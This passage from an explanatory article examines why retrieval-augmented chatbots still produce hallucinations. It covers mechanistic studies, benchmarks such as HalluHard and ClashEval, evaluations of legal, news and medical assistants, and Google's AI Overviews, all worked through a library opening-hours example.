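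A harder test asked models to report recent news on 100 topics. A SeeKeR model with 1.5 billion parameters included false information in 58% of its answers, compared with 62% for the much larger GPT-3 without search. Models can wrongly combine facts even from a single document. One SeeKeR answer credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander, because a web page it had retrieved mentioned both writers.

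*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) scaled the approach up to 175 billion parameters and reported factual errors in 2.1% of replies. In the same test, the rate was 3.1% for BlenderBot 2, 3.8% for SeeKeR and 5.1% for the original BlenderBot. The original's rate was 9.1% in the earlier test, which is a reason not to compare such figures across studies. The original also had fewer chances to be wrong, since workers rated only 14.7% of its replies knowledgeable, compared with 46.4% of BlenderBot 3's.

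BlenderBot 3 also answered questions about current events alongside InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had no web search in the test. Judges considered BlenderBot 3 more up to date by 82% to 18%, but they split 51% to 49% on which model was more truthful. BlenderBot 3 sometimes copied outdated or incorrect search results, while InstructGPT more often abstained by replying that it hadn't heard anything about the topic lately.

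## Why do chatbots still invent facts when they have retrieved evidence?

Later models use search much better than BlenderBot 3 did, at least on short questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% without web access. With search, GPT-4o Search Preview scored 90% and GPT-5-thinking 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues. The two models with search are also stronger, so search doesn't account for the whole gap. About 3% of the test is faulty, which leaves little room for improvement.

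A SimpleQA question has one short answer, and a web page often states it directly. For a longer answer, a chatbot has to select facts from several pages, connect them and put them in its own words. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, even when every page is accurate.

### Evidence changes the odds

In RAG, the retrieved text becomes part of the model's input. The text can raise or lower any token's score, but it can't rule a token out, because softmax gives every token some probability.

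Suppose the help desk's model learned an old timetable in training. It gives "6" a score of 3 and "5" a score of 2 as the next token after "On Saturdays the library closes at". The odds of "5" against "6" are e^(2 − 3), or about 0.37 to 1, so "5" has a 27% chance if these are the only two candidates. The retriever then supplies the current opening-hours page, which raises the score for "5" from 2 to 6. The odds become e^(6 − 3), or about 20 to 1, and the chance of "5" rises to 95%. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will still tell about five users in a hundred that the library closes at 6.

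The page might also have a weaker effect, perhaps because it is long and the timetable is near the middle. If it adds only 0.5 to the score for "5", the chance of "5" is 38%. Even a model that always picks the most likely token would then write "6", although the right answer is on the page.

Other errors arise in the same way. A page that doesn't mention Saturday barely changes either score, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Two pages with different closing times can raise both scores, and the reply may give one library's hours as the other's. After correctly writing "5 p.m.", the model can also add that the café stays open until 7, which no page mentions.

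### Copying and stored knowledge inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked inside language models for the two influences in this example. Each layer of a model has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information forward from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text, and some of them, called copying heads, specialize in carrying a token forward more or less unchanged. Feed-forward networks hold much of what the model learned in training. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, from which the model finally computes its token scores.

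The researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in a version with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They ran it on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG replies in which people had marked the hallucinations, and measured each influence separately:

- The external context score estimates how much of the retrieved text survives in the reply. For each new token, the program finds the 10% of retrieved tokens that a head attends to most, averages their vectors and compares the average with the new token's vector.
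- The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward network adds from training. The program works out which next token the model would favor just before the network and just after it, and measures the difference between the two probability distributions.

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful replies than for hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher on average for hallucinated replies, especially in the later layers. The heads most closely associated with hallucination also tended to be copying heads. They had usually attended to the right part of the retrieved text, but the model lost the information while generating the reply. In the library example, the model found "5 p.m." on the page, but its later layers then made "6" more likely again.

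A correlation of this kind doesn't show which component causes the errors, so the researchers altered the model. They added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful replies more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. This is good evidence that accurate replies depend on these components, but weaker evidence about what causes ordinary hallucinations, which happen without added noise. The reverse experiment adds a little support. When the program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks at risky tokens, GPT-4o judged the replies somewhat more truthful.

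Sun and colleagues also combined the two scores into a hallucination detector. It scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on RAGTruth for three Llama models, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is slightly ahead of the best existing methods but far enough from perfect to show that the two scores don't capture everything that goes wrong. The largest of the models had only 13 billion parameters, and the same components may not fail in the same way in a current chatbot.

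A detector can also ignore the model's internals and compare the finished reply with the evidence. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that models fabricate names, dates and quantities even when the retrieved text contains the right ones. A checker that compares whole sentences easily misses this, since "On Saturdays the library closes at 6 p.m." differs from the truth by one character. Their program therefore extracts each name and number from the reply and looks for it in the best-matching passage. For numbers, it calculates

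consistency = numbers found in both texts ÷ numbers found in either

If the reply has only a 6 and the passage only a 5, the consistency is 0 ÷ 2 = 0. The program then repeats the comparison with small changes, such as removing the strongest passage, and treats any match that disappears as unreliable. On the larger Llama 2 model, the method scored about 0.88 on the same kind of scale. It should be good at catching a wrong digit, but it would probably be worse at catching a reply that gives the main library the science branch's closing time, because that 6 is in the evidence.

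### When the evidence is incomplete

Retrieval often brings back text that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate the errors models make with such text from the errors they make when the answer is there. They define a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer exists given the information in the text.

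Text can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question "What country does Ali live in?" but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a program can apply it without knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, and the researchers used it to sort questions from three standard collections by whether their text was sufficient. In one collection, whose questions each combine two to four linked facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text.

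All the models tested did better when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question, but they still failed on some of those questions, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some had the necessary facts but combined them incorrectly. Even a perfect retriever would therefore not be enough. Part of this error rate comes from the scoring, though, because a few questions had official answers that conflicted with the retrieved text.

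Retrieval also made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of this drop in abstention is intended, since a model that has just received the answer should stop abstaining. But the models also answered when the text was insufficient, and many of those answers were wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident. A model would not lose points for this overconfidence in the tests that reward guessing.

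Making the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient to answer a question would also discard a lot of right answers, since models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they already knew the answer from training, and sometimes the text supplied the one piece they were missing. A few questions offered only two choices, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess had an even chance.

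Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model predicted hallucinations from these two signals, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was above a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by 2–10%. Training models on examples that said "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

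Many newer systems can search again when the first results are inadequate. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this agentic RAG. The language model decides what to search for, reads the results, and then either searches again or gives a final answer. At the help desk, it could look for another page if it detects that the first covers only weekdays. But if it wrongly infers that weekday hours also apply on Saturday, that error is added to its notes and affects every later step.

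Some newer models are very good at recognizing when the information they are asked for is missing altogether. In *HALC-Bench*, an industry test updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked 204 questions about measurements that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5 never invented evidence, while GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5 ran as an agent, which may have helped. A measurement that doesn't exist may also be an unusually easy case. In an experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily about made-up artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. They think an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to make a model guess.

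### Real sources, unsupported details

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard, which appeared in February 2026, because search had made tests like SimpleQA too easy. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The chatbot must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming.

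A judging program splits the answers into claims, finds each cited source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. Because this includes true statements with the wrong citation, these rates are higher than the share of false statements. For programming, the program instead marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a nonexistent package, function or option.

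To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested with and without search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
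| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or for Opus 4.5 on programming. Their rates rose by about two and three points respectively, but increases that small could be chance. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 without search had a rate of 46.4% with no reasoning before its answer and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. The rate didn't fall steadily across the settings in between, but the amount of reasoning evidently mattered more than search did.

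The judging program also makes mistakes. Two people checked whether the sources supported about 120 claims from the research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims, and the program matched their agreed verdicts 87.9% of the time. So some of the remaining 30% may be claims that the program wrongly rejected, but errors of that size could not produce a drop from 60% to 30%.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two ways a claim could fail:

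| Model | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search eliminated most of the invented references, but it did much less to stop the models from attributing unsupported content to real ones. Even with search, half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims included unsupported content. In one such claim, flagged by the judge, the chatbot cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

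A likely reason is that the models found the papers without reading them. Paper titles appear widely online, but the details of a method or result are often only in a PDF, and the models could not open PDFs from their search results. They had the paper's topic and made up the details. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often, whereas GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which probably explains much of the difference between their rates of invented facts. If so, Opus 4.5's lower rate partly reflects its use of sources that are easier to read.

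This kind of error is harder for users to catch than a made-up reference. Anyone who clicks on a link to a nonexistent page will see that it doesn't exist, but if the help desk cites the library's real page on overdue books and adds a fine that the page doesn't mention, the user has to read the whole page to find the error.

### Errors that return in later turns

On HalluHard's legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A model's input includes its own earlier replies, so a reference it invented in the first turn looks much like any other text it could use. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. In the earlier experiment with false birth dates, a planted error had little effect on the rest of the biography, but a citation is easier to reuse because the next answer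 on the same subject also needs one.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since at least 80% of the wrong references were not repeated. Follow-up questions may be harder because users who have received an overview tend to ask for details, which are what the models get wrong. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations started with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a single function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things. How the questions change may matter as much as the number of turns.

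### Legal research tools

Many of HalluHard's legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of commercial RAG products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate US legal research, had promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers put more than 200 questions to three of the companies' tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without any documents. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad.

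The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations for their key claims counted as incomplete. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated in 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

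Some of that improvement came from answering less. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers 62% of the time. Direct answers from Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more places for an error.

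The tools often had the right case and misread it. One court opinion described how the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced that it would recognize users' rights to their digital creations, but Westlaw's tool wrote that the court had recognized those rights. Another answer gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in the case it cited. Court opinions summarize each side's arguments before rejecting some of them, so a model can copy a sentence accurately and still get the law wrong. The tool also made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

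When somebody asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it retrieved a real case. A retriever always returns its best match, however poor, and Magesh and colleagues think this case matched because one party was named William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. The citation linked to a real case, so it was hallucination-free in the narrowest sense, but the model presented that case as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions.

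### News assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested general assistants on the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June of that year, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own views.

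The broadcasters found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. This figure includes faults such as a missing link, although news reports often quote it as an error rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and Gemini raised the total with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its responses. The figure closest to a hallucination rate is the 20% of responses with major accuracy problems, which include outdated information as well as hallucinated details (EBU, 2025). The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and marked the answers themselves, so an independent panel might have been more lenient.

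The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, they gave responses with significant issues other than sourcing 47% of the time. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, which can produce a wrong death toll even if each article was correct when published. In a single response to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, Copilot said that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on April 21, 2025. It may have added a retrieved date to an answer it had learned in training, but the study had no access to the assistant's internal workings to confirm this.

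Quotations are a particularly clear case because the assistant only has to copy them. Of the 1,053 responses that included a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with it. A union leader told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions". A model generates a quotation token by token, as it does all its text, so a common phrase can replace the speaker's own. A program that pasted in the stored sentence could not have made this mistake.

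The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions on local topics. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had tried to fill a gap with explanation where a reporter would have written that nobody knew yet. Quality seems to have improved, with the share of responses to the BBC's own questions that had significant issues falling from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is only rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones.

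### Heart-failure advice

A chatbot with search doesn't necessarily have a lower error rate than a different product without it. Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, asked four chatbots 108 common questions about heart failure in August 2025. Two reviewers trained in heart surgery checked every response against an American clinical guideline and other medical evidence. They counted a response as hallucinated if at least one medically meaningful statement contradicted the guideline, lacked evidence, applied advice to the wrong group of patients or could mislead.

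| Chatbot | Web retrieval | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | off | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | off | 7.4% |
| Copilot | on | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | on | 14.8% |

The two chatbots with retrieval did worst, but only Perplexity's rate was significantly higher than those of the chatbots without retrieval. The products run on different models with different instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether retrieval helped or hurt any of them. The answers to common questions about heart failure are also well documented, so a strong model has less to gain from search than it would on a question about an obscure research paper. To measure the effect of retrieval on this kind of advice, someone would have to ask the same chatbot the same 108 questions with search on and off.

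## What happens when the stored or retrieved content is wrong?

Web search can improve a chatbot's advice on heart failure only if the pages it finds are accurate. A system that faithfully quotes or paraphrases its source also repeats the source's errors.

### What people add to their sources

Many research systems take their stored replies from old conversations between people. Dinan and colleagues' retrieval-based chatbots, for example, drew theirs from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection in which "wizards" wrote replies with a snippet of Wikipedia text in front of them. The snippets averaged only 27 words. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists compare 200 of the wizards' replies with their snippets. The linguists found 19.7% of the replies wholly unsupported and 42.3% partly unsupported, or 62% in all. In a larger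 round, four online workers judged 4,000 replies and put the total at 74.4%.

Most of these replies may have been honest. A reply counted as unsupported if the snippet did not fully back it up, even if it was true. For example, if a wizard with a snippet about the origins of Gouda added "I love it on toast", the reply would have counted as unsupported. About half of the unsupported content was opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The rest included extra facts, and the study did not check how many of those were true. But a remark that was true of its writer can become false when a program repeats it, as with the chatbot that claimed to own a Kindle.

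The same linguists judged 200 replies from each of three generative models that had trained on these conversations and received the snippet as input. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model, DoHA builds on BART, and CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with extra signals that steer it toward supported statements:

| Writer | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported and suited to the conversation | Supported but unresponsive |
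|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The remaining replies were vague, such as "Sounds good." GPT-2 learned to add material, as people do, and did it more often than they did. CTRL added much less, but 42.0% of its replies did not properly respond to the other speaker. Most of those copied much or all of the snippet without adapting it to the conversation. So although CTRL produced unsupported replies far less often than people did, it also produced fewer replies that were both supported and suitable.

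### Facts that expire

A chatbot can repeat a statement that was true when it was written but has since become false. Three of the models that Shuster and colleagues tested replied to the same fan of Thierry Henry. BART-Large, which had no documents, invented a birth year of 1931 and a spell in England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the correct year, 1977, and described Henry as a French football coach and former player. FiD-RAG also gave the correct year but described him as the current manager of Monaco, a job he had already left.

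With five passages, FiD-RAG had the lowest hallucination rate in that study, but using evidence well did not protect it when the evidence was out of date. RAG-Token's description stayed true because it was less specific. Writers of a reply pool face the same choice between specific replies and ones that stay true. "See our website for today's hours" will stay accurate for longer than "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m.", but it is less helpful.

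*HoH* (2025) tests RAG systems with current passages, outdated passages, both or neither. Models did fairly well with only current passages. Adding outdated ones substantially lowered accuracy and increased harmful answers, and outdated passages alone were riskier than no relevant passages. A help-desk model given last year's timetable may therefore do worse than one given no timetable, since a model without any evidence might abstain.

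News assistants often gave outdated answers in the broadcasters' tests. Like Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini named Francis as pope after his death (RNZ, 2025). In the part of the EBU and BBC study covering the German broadcaster DW, answers still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. As with Copilot's answer, it is unclear whether these errors came from old web pages or from training.

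### A vetted website compared with Google

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested how much the choice of source matters. It compared six chatbots that answered cancer questions in Japanese. Two used only the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review before publication. Two used the top Google results, and two had no source. One chatbot in each pair ran on GPT-4 and the other on GPT-3.5.

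The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions. The vetted website covered 31 of them. The other 31 reflected common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, a public forum, that the website did not address. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a nonexistent name or term, incorrect information, or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm:

| Source and model | Answered, covered questions | With a hallucination | Answered, uncovered questions | With a hallucination |
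|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted website, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | none |
| Vetted website, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 2 | 0 of 31 | none |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 3 | 22 of 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 12 | 31 of 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 15 | 31 of 31 | 10 |

The study's hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of questions asked, including those that a chatbot declined to answer. On covered questions, GPT-4's rate was 0% with the vetted website and 6% with Google. Without a source, the rate over all 62 questions was 37% for GPT-4 and 40% for GPT-3.5.

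GPT-4 hallucinated on 6 of the 31 uncovered questions (19%) with Google and on 11 (35%) without a source. But with Google it answered only 16 of the questions, so 38% of the answers it gave contained a hallucination, compared with 35% without a source. Google made GPT-4 answer less often, but there is no sign that it made the answers more reliable. The chatbots with the vetted website declined all 31 questions, which kept them from giving bad advice but left those users without an answer.

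The sample was small, so GPT-4's perfect score doesn't prove that its real hallucination rate was close to zero. A chatbot that hallucinated in 10% of its answers would still have about a one-in-ten chance of giving 22 in a row without one. One author did most of the reviewing and consulted a colleague on doubtful cases. Both models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better with any of the sources.

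The researchers also didn't check whether the pages from Google were accurate, so some of the hallucinations may have been errors in the sources and others invented claims. When one question asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, both Google chatbots recommended turkey tail, a claim without good evidence. The claim may have come from a web page, but GPT-4 gave the same answer with no source, so the model could also have learned it in training.

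### When a document contradicts the model

A generator has one possible defense against a false document that a retriever lacks, which is that it may have learned the right answer in training. The risk that a source error reaches the user is

P(source error in the answer) = P(retrieved text is false) × P(system follows it when it is false)

If the retrieved text is a stored reply, the second probability is 1. For RAG, it depends on the model and its instructions.

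Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models adopt a wrong answer from a document, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and places. They recorded each model's answer without a document, then gave it a document containing either the correct value or an altered one. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the Claude Opus of that period. When the model was wrong and the document was right, both models used the document about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus was better at rejecting false documents and about as good at accepting correct ones.

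Models were less likely to accept an error if it was implausible. One question asked where a man was born, and the correct answer was the city of Simferopol. GPT-4o repeated the error when the researchers changed the document to say Sevastopol, but answered Simferopol when they changed it to "Simpsonsopolis". Models were also more likely to abandon their own answer if they had given it a low probability. Neither tendency offers much protection against an old closing time, because it is as plausible as the new one and the model probably never learned either with any confidence.

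In a simpler test of newer models, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question in an earlier turn, those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models were more resistant on well-known subjects. When GPT-5.5 had already answered, it gave the false answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the most popular ones.

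These figures overstate how often the models abandoned a correct answer, because the five models tested answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. The questions were also mostly about films, books and other creative works, and the models were given a single false sentence, which is much simpler than a page of search results.

Instructions had the largest effect in the study. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When the models were instead told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, whose weights are publicly available, still gave it 51% and 71% of the time.

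A library can't simply adopt the second instruction. Its chatbot looks up the opening hours because the model's training data are not a reliable source for them. San José's chatbot has standing instructions to answer from the documents, which protect users from claims the model invents but also make the chatbot more likely to repeat mistakes in the library's documents.

A compromise is to tell the model to use the document unless it conflicts with established facts. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions whose documents they had altered, for instance by swapping a name. The instruction raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. They also tested a longer procedure, in which the model writes down its own answer and the document's, compares them, finds the claim that causes any conflict, and checks that claim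 against established history or science.

The longer procedure reached 78.1% on the altered documents. On the original documents, however, it scored only 67.2%, while ordinary RAG scored 84.9%. If q is the share of documents that are wrong, the two methods are equally accurate when

84.9(1 − q) + 63.0q = 67.2(1 − q) + 78.1q

This gives a q of about 0.54, so at these accuracy rates the longer procedure would be worth using only if more than half of the retrieved documents were wrong. In that case, repairing the collection would make more sense.

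Common misconceptions are especially difficult, perhaps because the model also saw them in training. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini popular false beliefs as its only documents, and ordinary RAG answered just 15.0% of 500 questions correctly. The longer procedure raised that to 62.0%. The test was a deliberate worst case. Without a test of the same questions with no documents, it is unclear how many errors the documents caused.

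Instructing a model to abstain is not a dependable safeguard against wrong content, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a controlled study of small models. A page with the wrong closing time looks like a complete answer to a question about closing times, so the model has no obvious reason to abstain. People can also plant false pages for a retriever to find, and a model that relies on its documents may repeat these as readily as honest mistakes.

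### Rocks, glue and AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from search results, available to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared examples of bad advice, including suggestions to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, attributed the rock advice to a lack of serious pages on the subject. Practically nobody had ever searched for how many rocks to eat. But a satirical article had addressed the question, and a geology software company had republished it on its website. The overview linked to that page, one of the few that discussed eating rocks.

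9to5Google traced the glue advice to a ten-year-old joke on Reddit. Google argued that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate as other language-model products might, because it designed them to show only information that top web results support. That defense is fair if hallucinating means saying something the source does not support, since the joke did support the advice, but the advice was still wrong for someone making pizza. Google also acknowledged that overviews had misread web pages in a small number of cases, and it said that many of the most alarming screenshots were fake.

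Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and humor, and restricted forum content that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of questions where they hadn't been helpful. These measures reduce the number of bad pages that reach the model, without relying on it to recognize a joke.

9to5Google reported that after journalists wrote about AI Overviews' advice to put glue on pizza, AI Overviews used their articles as sources and repeated the advice. An article that ridicules a false claim usually quotes it, so the article can score highly as a match for the question.

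Gemini later had a similar problem with satire. According to RNZ, when Radio France asked about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute at Donald Trump's inauguration, Gemini repeated as fact a crude joke that apparently came from a comedian's column.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) treats the quality of an overview's sources and the fidelity of its claims as separate questions. An overview can misrepresent an excellent source or accurately summarize a poor one, so a claim can be false even when the cited page supports it.

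Poor sources matter most on subjects that attract misinformation. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, give the example of someone who overhears that the city council is planning new restrictions under a program called "15-minute cities" and searches for the term. The person is likely to see an AI-generated summary at the top of the results before opening any of its sources.

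### Checking and correcting the sources

The most direct remedy is to check the documents in advance and restrict the chatbot to them, as the Japanese researchers did. But documents that are acceptable individually can still conflict with each other. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) built a RAG chatbot for community health workers in India, using government guidelines and training handbooks. In a pilot with 374 questions, it gave nine inaccurate answers, three of which resulted from discrepancies in government-approved documents, for example over doses. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates.

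To follow that instruction, a system needs the date each document was last updated. It also needs today's date, as the University of Delaware's library chatbot did. A library could also record when somebody last checked each page and leave out pages that nobody had checked for a year. The date of the latest edit is less useful, because a librarian might correct a phone number on a page and overlook the old closing time below it.

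Duplicates make updating harder. San José's collection holds both Kingbot's old answers and the library's web pages, so if both mention the Saturday closing time, the staff have to change it in both places. If they change it in only one, the retriever may find the old time, the new one or both.

Experts can also correct a chatbot's answers while people are using it. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, followed CataractBot for 24 weeks at an eye hospital in Bangalore, where 318 patients and the people accompanying them sent it 1,992 messages about cataract surgery. CataractBot answered on WhatsApp from the hospital's documents, usually within seconds, and marked its medical and logistical answers as unverified. A doctor or patient coordinator then confirmed or corrected them, and a senior surgeon decided which of the experts' answers to add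 to the documents.

The experts corrected 18.06% of the answers. In 76.08% of those cases, they added information, often because the chatbot had replied that it didn't know. Relatively few corrections fixed factual errors, and most of the factual changes to medical answers reflected the doctors' own preferences. The researchers found hallucinations in the answers to only five messages. The collection's main weakness was therefore missing information, which the corrections helped to supply. The share of answers that experts rated accurate and complete rose from 65.60% in the first four weeks to 84.62% in the last four. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from changes in what people asked.

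Experts took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes to verify an answer, and a patient could have acted on a mistake before then. Logistical questions went unverified much more often than medical ones, mainly because so many arrived the day before surgery. Many logistical questions also depended on one patient's schedule, so the experts could not add a correction that would help anyone else.

ASHABot reduced this work by consulting experts only when it could not find an answer in its documents. It sent those questions to several nurse-midwives and combined their replies, using a majority vote if they disagreed. This takes less of the experts' time than checking every answer, but it can't catch errors in the documents, because no expert sees an answer drawn from them before the health worker does.

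Experts can also introduce contradictions. CataractBot told a patient to wait 10 days after surgery before taking a head bath, and one doctor approved the answer. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that version to the collection too. The chatbot then told some patients "10 days", others "2 weeks" and others "10-14 days", while doctors kept changing the answer to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the collection. A retrieval-based system with both replies in its pool would need a similar arrangement, because its retriever could otherwise return advice from a doctor who had never treated the patient.

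## How can a true stored reply be the wrong answer?

Advice to wait two weeks before washing their hair may be right for one surgeon's patients and wrong for another's. Checking the stored reply for errors won't catch this, because the reply contains none. The problem arises only when the retriever pairs the reply with a question it doesn't suit.

### What a reply leaves to its context

"We close at 5 p.m." is neither true nor false until we know who "we" are and which day it is. The main library's staff had no need to spell that out when they wrote it. But if the user is asking about the science branch, which closes at 6 p.m., the same words give the wrong closing time. Replies can depend on their context in other ways too:

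| What varies | Stored reply | Right for | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "We close at 5 p.m." | the main library | the science branch |
| Date | "We're closed tomorrow." | the day before a holiday | most other days |
| What a pronoun refers to | "Yes, you can renew it online." | a book | a borrowed laptop |
| What the reply takes for granted | "Your card will work once you pay the fine." | someone who owes a fine | someone whose card has expired |
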